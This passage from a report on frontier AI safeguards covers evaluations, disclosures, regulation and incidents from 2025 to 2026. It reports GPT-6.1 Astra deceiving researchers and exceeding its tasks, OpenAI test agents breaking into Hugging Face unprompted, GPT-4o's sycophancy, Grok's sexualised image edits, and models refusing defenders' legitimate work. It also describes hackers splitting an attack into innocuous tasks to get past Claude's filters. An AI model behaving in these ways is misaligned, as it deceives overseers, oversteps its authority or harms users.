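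By then, tests could no longer rule out many dangerous abilities. On a test of practical virology, frontier models outscored almost all expert virologists, even on questions about the experts' own specialties. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that models were rapidly reaching the top scores on the public benchmarks that developers reported. The real risk was still hard to judge, because such tests leave out much of the difficulty of laboratory work. The AI Lab Watch post argues that developers had already claimed that slightly older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro, were safe without showing that they lacked dangerous abilities.

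A developer that relies on safeguards has to show that its filters stop misuse of the hosted model and that its security stops anyone from stealing the weights, since a thief can run the model without the filters. A broken filter matters little if the model can't do much damage, but it could be disastrous for a model that the developer concedes may be dangerous.

### What outsiders could check

The AI Lab Watch post compared what the four companies had published by August 2025.

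| Company | Evidence about misuse of the hosted model | Claim about theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A reasonable outline of its filters and decent evidence that they were robust | Protected against most attackers, including organised criminals, but not against some insiders |
| OpenAI | Also a reasonable outline and decent evidence, though less than Anthropic | Risk "sufficiently minimized", without saying which attackers it could stop |
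| Google DeepMind | Almost none | Met the second of five security levels |
| xAI | Said that it used filters, without describing them | Protected against motivated attackers other than states, without giving reasons |

The exception for insiders is wider than it looks, because an outside hacker can take over an employee's account. Anthropic added the exception shortly before the company had to meet the standard. The post's inference that Anthropic could not have met the old version is plausible but unproven. xAI said that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even under a jailbreak, yet the model did not refuse direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. xAI may have intended narrower filters, but readers could not tell from what it had published.

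Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of a dangerous test could help an attacker, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains all of the secrecy. The industry's own guide, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), sorts biological safeguards by function but makes no claim about which combination works best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

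### Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic has since published much more about its own failures. Its *Risk Report* (2026), issued on 14 August, covers events up to mid-July. The report's most important disclosure about misuse is that, for eleven months, the filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from contractors who rated and tested Claude's answers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's systems marked the contractors' traffic with a flag meant for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and the logging that would have let reviewers notice. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged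 that someone intent on making a weapon could probably have got a job testing the model.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses and no clearly concerning misuse.

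This is good evidence that misuse was not widespread, but weaker evidence that there was none. A red-teaming job would have been the best cover for a real attacker, and staff read fewer than a tenth of the flagged red-teaming transcripts. If five of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. Sonnet 5 may also have failed to flag some harmful conversations.

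Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It is more worried that it may have other gaps of the same kind. The company published its first Risk Report in February, while this gap was still open, and rated the risk from its models as "very low". It now says the rating should have been "low".

The August report describes a second failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used it for unassigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological filters blocking its answers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. Nobody needed a jailbreak in either case, and an attack success rate measured on the public product would not have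 revealed either problem.

### Estimating the residual risk

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary, explains how Anthropic estimated the risk from new kinds of biological weapon. The company multiplied three probabilities:

- a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group makes a serious attempt
- a 1% to 10% chance that the attempt succeeds in creating something much worse than Covid-19
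- a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the group uses the weapon or lets it escape.

For one group, the product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. Mowshowitz's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, ten times higher at both ends, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

Mowshowitz considers several of these estimates too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, given the history of such accidents. The chance of success should also depend on how much the AI helps, so it can't stay fixed as models improve. And if the estimates are as uncertain as Anthropic says, the true risk could lie above the range. Even so, he thinks the report's overall description of biological risk as low but not negligible is reasonable for now.

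Anthropic had also changed the threshold for this risk from AI that could "significantly help" people make new weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may already give relevant groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have crossed the old one. There may be sound reasons for the change, because a threshold that almost any capable model crosses does little to guide decisions. But a threshold is useful because it is set before anyone knows which models will cross it. Mowshowitz argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule when a model is about to break it.

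Outside scrutiny of the report has been limited. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request an external review but had not done so. Mowshowitz was nonetheless impressed that Anthropic had disclosed so many embarrassing mistakes. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Comparisons between companies can therefore mislead, because the company that looks for faults and reports them will appear to have the most.

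### GovAI's proposed standard

The reports so far follow no common format, so a reader can't use them to tell which company's safeguards are better. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from a research centre on AI governance, proposes a remedy in seven recommendations:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each kind of biological risk and a false positive rate for harmless prompts.
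2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is when they do.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model.
4. State how the requirements rise as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, even within one capability tier.
5. Report how new findings change the assessment.
6. Give vetted researchers access to abilities that other users can't have.
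7. Add other oversight wherever the restrictions on those researchers are looser.

The third recommendation addresses Anthropic's contractor problem. The public version of Claude had filters and the version on the contractors' platforms did not, so one verdict for the model could not have been right for both. The fourth would make a developer tighten its safeguards gradually, whereas under a system of tiers, a model that has just crossed a threshold may face the same requirements as one close to the next.

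GovAI's researchers say that current tests mostly cover model-level safeguards and leave out account checks and monitoring after release. They sketch a way to combine all these layers into "safeguard levels", each adequate against a certain kind of attacker. They have not yet fully developed this approach, and their recommendations are not binding.

### Releases restricted, delayed and cancelled

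In 2026 several assessments changed what companies released. In the spring, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected companies and government agencies, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The limited release gave defenders time to fix their systems. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls the decision an ad hoc success that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

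Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts that within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. According to SecureBio, which studies biological risks, officials feared that people could bypass the safeguards and use the model's offensive abilities, and they improvised their response. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's latest Sol model. The government in effect rejected a company's judgment of its own residual risk without an agreed test for doing so.

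By August, Anthropic was heavily using a more capable model, known only as Model 2, for its own work and had no plans to release it. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that OpenAI was meanwhile slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities. After a short delay, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September.

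On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the internal tests, in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had given it.

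The problem was the model's own behavior. Filters for dangerous topics would not have solved it, because an assistant can deceive its user or exceed its instructions while doing ordinary work. OpenAI decided against the release even though it expected the model to be a major improvement, which makes this one of the clearest examples of a pre-deployment assessment stopping a release. The commercial cost was probably modest, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

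Anthropic's decision that month did concern its filters. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

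The harm from an occasional jailbreak depends on what the model behind the filter can do, so a filter that was adequate for one model may be inadequate for the next, even if it still blocks the same share of attacks. The attacks used in testing had also improved. Anthropic had set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October with an automated system, which it tested against the results of bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. It is not clear whether those tests led to the pause.

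Both companies made these decisions by their own standards. Until a company publishes the pass mark and the result, outsiders can't tell how far short the model or filter fell, or how much improvement would be enough. But Anthropic now lets staff from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture work inside the company with access similar to that of employees.

### The promise to pause alone

In February 2026, nine months before this pause, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. Its first policy (Anthropic, 2023) had committed the company to hold back a model if the required safeguards were not ready, and a new version, RSP 3.0, weakened that commitment. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), the company's reasons were competition and the lack of federal regulation.

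Anthropic set out the reasoning more fully in June, in a report summarised by Fudan University. It argued that if one laboratory stops while its competitors continue, it falls behind technically and commercially, and the dangerous models are still built. Anthropic therefore supported a pause only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could verify that the others had done so.

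The argument has some force, because a careful developer that drops out of the race also loses its influence over safety research and regulation. But every company can use the same reasoning to say that its own contribution to the total risk is small because the others are continuing, and if they all do, nobody stops. The conditions are also very demanding, and the proposal would have to define what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the laboratories' proposals defined none of these.

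The AI Lab Watch post quotes clauses from 2025 that already let companies relax their safeguards in response to competitors. Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. OpenAI could relax its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and they stayed more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it might not follow if others did not.

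By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks. The decision in November shows that a company can still hold back a model without having promised to. But under the weaker policy, outsiders can't predict that choice or hold the company to account if it decides otherwise.

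### China's numerical pass marks

Governments have begun to set minimums that do not depend on companies' promises, and China's are the most specific. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003), which specifies what providers should test. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in practice from November 2025 and kept the main pass marks.

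| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training data | Random sample | No more than 5% illegal or harmful material |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
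| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Because of the last two rows, a model can't pass by refusing everything. The Chinese standard is unusual among legal rules in limiting over-refusal as well as harmful answers.

A model can pass despite giving unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions and answering 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. With a sample of only 300, a model that would refuse 93% of such questions overall still has about a one in ten chance of reaching the 95% pass mark. None of the pass marks is based on attack success rate, so a model could meet all of them and still be vulnerable to a common jailbreak.

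The tests also reflect the Chinese government's priorities. TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. One group covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or harming the national image, alongside terrorism and obscenity. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in services such as medical advice. Chemical and biological weapons appear only among long-term risks that providers should watch, and have no pass mark. A high score is therefore evidence that a provider controls a model's ordinary answers, including politically sensitive ones, but it is little evidence about the catastrophic misuse that worries Western developers.

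The form of the standard is still worth copying. It specifies the sample size, the number of acceptable failures and the limit on needless refusals, so two people looking at the same results should agree on whether the model passed.

### Duties without pass marks in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on procedure. As Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It does not specify which technical tests count as good evidence.

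The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, details some of the EU AI Act's requirements. It lists four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

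The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The framework must cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

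Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. For the smallest company in this class, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law also gives companies an incentive to promise very little in their frameworks, since that leaves them less to violate.

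| Rule | What the company has to do | Required level of performance |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI standard | Test training data, answers and refusals | Numerical pass marks |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report to the AI Office | Risks must be acceptable by criteria that the company sets out in its framework |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | None beyond the company's own framework |

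A single pass mark would be harder to set for biological weapons than for everyday content. Regulators would have to choose the attackers, how long they get and how much help counts as dangerous, and revise all three as models improve. This difficulty is a good reason for the European and Californian approach, but that approach leaves most decisions about what is safe enough to the company.

Some developers now want stricter laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that US legislation require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies. The legislation would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the frontier advances. According to Johnson, Amodei prefers rules that block a new model until its safeguards are ready over rules that limit computing power, because the first kind would reward companies for building safer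 technology.

### Twelve frameworks graded against 65 criteria

SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks, so the contents of those frameworks now matter legally. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

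The researchers also combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling", which is the score one company could get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards | 21% | 54% |
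| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the largest gap, probably because companies can borrow practices from other industries. For example, they could appoint an executive responsible for risk without any advance in AI research. Only Anthropic described such a position in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The low ceiling for risk analysis suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

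Almost no company had a process for finding kinds of risk that it had not already listed. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A company might rule out "severe" harm without saying how likely or how large the harm would have to be. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of risk with a measure of control, so that if a model scores above a stated level on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards must also reach a stated score, and the company pauses if they can't. Most companies instead wrote in their frameworks that they "may consider" such steps or would take them "as appropriate". A regulator would find it very hard to prove that a company had broken a promise worded like that.

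### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly. For its Summer 2026 index, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The areas include safety frameworks, risk assessment, whistleblowing, military use and plans for controlling much more powerful AI. Emmerson and colleagues instead rated the same nine companies by testing their models. Their dashboard draws on 19 public benchmarks for the four risks in the EU's Code, and higher scores indicate greater safety.

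| Company | Institute's overall grade | Institute's grade for safety framework | Emmerson and colleagues' score for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 67.5 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 50.9 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 33.9 |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | 59.3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 48.3 |
| xAI | F | D | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 31.6 |
| Mistral | F | F | 17.9 |

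Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second overall for both their practices and their models' behaviour, and DeepSeek and Mistral come last on both. The two rankings differ a great deal in between. xAI is seventh for practices but third for behaviour, while Meta is fourth for practices and seventh for behaviour. A company's models can therefore do better or worse on these tests than its practices would suggest.

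The institute's grades depend on judgment, since each expert chose how much weight to give the evidence within an area. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, so a low grade may partly reflect a company's failure to respond. The grades also combine matters as different as a model's filters and the company's defence contracts, so readers can learn little from them about whether the filters work.

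One problem with testing models is how to summarise the results. Emmerson and colleagues put each harmful request to 18 models in several forms, changing the wording or placing it in a realistic workplace scenario. When they counted only the worst answer to each request instead of the average, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Part of the fall is automatic, because the lowest of several scores is below their average whenever the scores differ. But a person trying to misuse a model can keep rewording a request until one version works, so the worst answer matters more for deliberate misuse.

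The dashboard can also take account of how capable a model is. It combines the safety score s with a capability score c, both out of 100, as

s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w,

where the user chooses the weight w between 0 and 1. Suppose a model scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability. Its rating is 80 if w is 0, about 57 if w is 0.5, and 40 if w is 1. The same model can therefore look quite safe or rather dangerous depending on a choice that has no correct answer. In a small survey of the dashboard's users, 20 of 21 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not.

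A more basic limitation of framework grades is that Stelling and colleagues assessed only whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. They gave Anthropic their highest score in December 2025, when the company's biological filters had already been off for contractors for seven months.

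## Failures and trade-offs in actual use, 2025 and 2026

Unlike framework grades, failures in real products show whether a company ran a check, whether the check worked, and whether anyone acted on the result.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

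OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often favour responses that agree with them, so this signal could encourage flattery. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

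An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer a score of 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes give them 0.5 and 0.9. If votes make up 10% of the combined score, the honest answer scores higher, 0.95 to 0.63. If they make up 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.70.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model also scored well on the standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the user trial had the same weakness as the new reward because both depended on what people liked. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users.

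Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI lacked the right test for this problem, so their impressions were its only warning. It gave more weight to the good numbers and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when they were hard to measure and users seemed happy. Its decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived researchers in tests, is consistent with that promise.

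### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would edit photographs of real people to put them in bikinis or underwear. Anyone could request an edit by replying to another person's post, and Grok posted the result publicly. Some of the photographs showed children.

xAI's rules already banned pornographic images of real people. How the company assessed the editing feature before release is not publicly known, but some of what was missing is obvious from the results. Grok did not require consent from the person in the photograph, and no output filter reliably stopped a sexualised edit of a real person. A filter for nudity alone would have missed many of these pictures, because a bikini is harmless in a holiday photograph and abusive when someone adds it to a stranger's portrait. The check has to compare the edited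 picture with the original.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, including about 23,000 of children. It classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled the results up to the 4.6 million that Grok had posted. The estimate for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. The group did not examine users' requests, so its total includes pictures of consenting adults and pictures that were already sexualised before Grok edited them. A narrower count by the *New York Times* found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. Both figures are far too high to be explained by a few users with an unusual jailbreak.

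Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement does not contradict the campaign group's estimate, which also counted images of children in underwear or sexual poses.

On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation in replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images, but Grok's separate app still offered the feature free. Five days later X announced that Grok would no longer let any user on X edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images where they were illegal.

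Reuters then had nine reporters test Grok with photographs of themselves and each other. They often told it that the person had not agreed or would be humiliated. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped posting such pictures, so the restrictions had worked for public posts but mostly failed in private use. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused the same requests, which is good evidence that xAI could have prevented this with existing methods.

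Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the images. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. Neither step is a finding that X broke the law. The Commission opened its case partly to establish whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them to its service, as EU law requires.

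### Users in distress

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the suit alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline but never stopped it. If so, the classifier worked, but OpenAI had no adequate response to the messages it flagged.

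The complaint also alleges that OpenAI weakened the model's instructions. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, the parents say, OpenAI told it to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard, and not to change the subject or end the conversation. In February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The complaint says Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. The timing fits the parents' argument but doesn't prove it, because his growing distress could also explain the increase.

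OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in a court filing that November, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product. The family's lawyer called the filing disturbing and said OpenAI had ignored their claims about a rushed launch, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI accused the family of quoting selected chats and gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

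Both sides' numbers could be correct. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still continue a conversation it should have handled very differently. Neither number shows what OpenAI's software or staff did after each flag, which matters most for judging the safeguard.

Messages about suicide are rare, so many flags are false, and cutting off someone in distress could do harm. These are good reasons not to end a conversation at every flag, but they weaken as flags accumulate on one account. Even if half of the 181 higher-scoring flags were mistakes, about 90 would be correct. A system that judges each message separately does not use this accumulated evidence.

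More cases followed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a California court had combined some of them into one proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight American states sued the company in October, making various claims, many similar to earlier ones against Meta. The states' claims, too, are allegations.

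### What retraining changed

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Four months later the company reported 900 million weekly users, of whom the same share would be about 1.35 million people a week.

More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or advised on the approach. OpenAI then retrained GPT-5 and compared it with earlier models in three ways.

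| Kind of conversation | Acceptable answers on hard test cases, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Fall in unacceptable answers in live traffic since August | Fall in unacceptable answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% and 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% and 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% and 97% | about 80% | 42% |

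All three measures improved, which is reasonable evidence that retraining helped. The clinicians' figures are the most conservative, although they come from a comparison with a different, older model. The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of the answers, so the figures depend on who is judging.

OpenAI chose the hard cases because models were likely to fail them, so the 9% failure rate for suicide and self-harm is much higher than the rate in ordinary use. The live-traffic figures are relative, and the company did not say what share of answers was unacceptable before or after. Those figures also depend on detecting the relevant conversations. None of the figures measures what happened to the users.

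OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further change for cases where danger becomes clear only over many messages or several chats. A separate model writes short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. Safe responses improved by 50% on difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% where danger was spread over several conversations. OpenAI does not state the starting rates, so these figures too are hard to interpret.

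The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as a sign of danger days after the conversation that produced the note. Users did not notice a difference in everyday chats, but those tests would not show how inaccurate notes affect the few people who have them.

Better chatbot answers do not bring in another person to help a user in danger. Parental controls introduced in September 2025 can alert parents to safety concerns about a teenager's use, and in February 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. These measures come closest to the response the Raines say was missing.

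### An espionage campaign in small pieces

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to break into organisations' computers. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said the hackers had attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

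The hackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company and divided the operation into small technical tasks, many of which security professionals request every day. The model and the filters assessed each request separately, so each could look acceptable even though the whole operation was clearly criminal.

Account monitoring can combine evidence that is weak in any one message. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. Each such request doubles the odds of an attack, so one request raises them to only about one in 50,000, but 20 raise them to about ten to one in favour. Real requests are not independent, so the evidence accumulates more slowly, but a long series still provides far more evidence than one message.

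The campaign also made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a person could type. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, spent ten days tracing the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and warned the affected organisations. Monitoring detected the campaign, but only after some of the attacks had succeeded.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic. Security researchers criticised the company for not publishing the technical traces that would let others check its findings or look for the same attackers. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secret information that was actually public, so the hackers had to check its work.

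### Defenders who were refused

After a campaign like this, a developer has good reason to block more requests about hacking. But the people who defend computer networks ask about the same things, because they need to take malicious programs apart, explain how an attack works and test whether it would succeed against their own systems.

*The safety penalty*, an essay from Cisco's security research group, Talos, uses its title to mean the time defenders lose when a model refuses to help with their work. Its main example is from July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was investigating a break-in. The company asked its usual hosted model to help analyse the evidence, and the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, delayed the company's response. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026)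 also reports that Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model, which it ran on its own computers.

According to the essay, attackers avoid this penalty because they can use open-weight models that rarely refuse or have been modified not to refuse. Most defenders can't switch as easily, because running a large model takes hardware and specialised staff. Willison (2026), a software developer, considers the Hugging Face case the strongest argument yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to protect.

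The argument is persuasive about emergencies but weaker as a case against safeguards in general. Restricting hosted models also keeps something valuable from attackers if those models are much better than open ones. If open models are nearly as good, as Talos says, defenders can use them too, provided they prepare in advance. The espionage group's choice of Claude suggests at least some capable attackers still preferred a hosted model in 2025. Talos gives no figures on how often models refuse defenders' requests and recommends that organisations start measuring this.

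The essay suggests that a company could remedy this by running its own model, renting computing power from a provider that adds no refusals, or automatically sending refused requests to a less restricted model. An industry could also share one model among its members. All of these move control of the safeguards from the developer to the customer. That is reasonable for a bank's security team, but a developer can't easily tell that team from a criminal asking for the same arrangement.

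Developers have responded with verified access, which relaxes some restrictions for people who prove their identity or professional need. OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers work such as looking for software flaws and carrying out authorised attacks on a client's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should help defenders get advanced AI before attackers have the same abilities.

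Verification takes time that a company under attack may not have, so companies need to get approval beforehand. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software may find it harder to prove their professional status than employees of large companies do. Users also have to hand over personal information and may have to let the developer keep records of sensitive investigations.

The developer also takes on risk. Vetting can miss someone who intends to misuse the model, as Anthropic acknowledged about its contractors, and someone can steal an approved account. A developer that loosens its filters therefore needs to monitor use more closely.

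### The break-in during a test

The intruders at Hugging Face were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were working on a set of very difficult hacking exercises inside isolated computers. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do, which is a normal part of a risk assessment, but in this case the assessment caused the harm.

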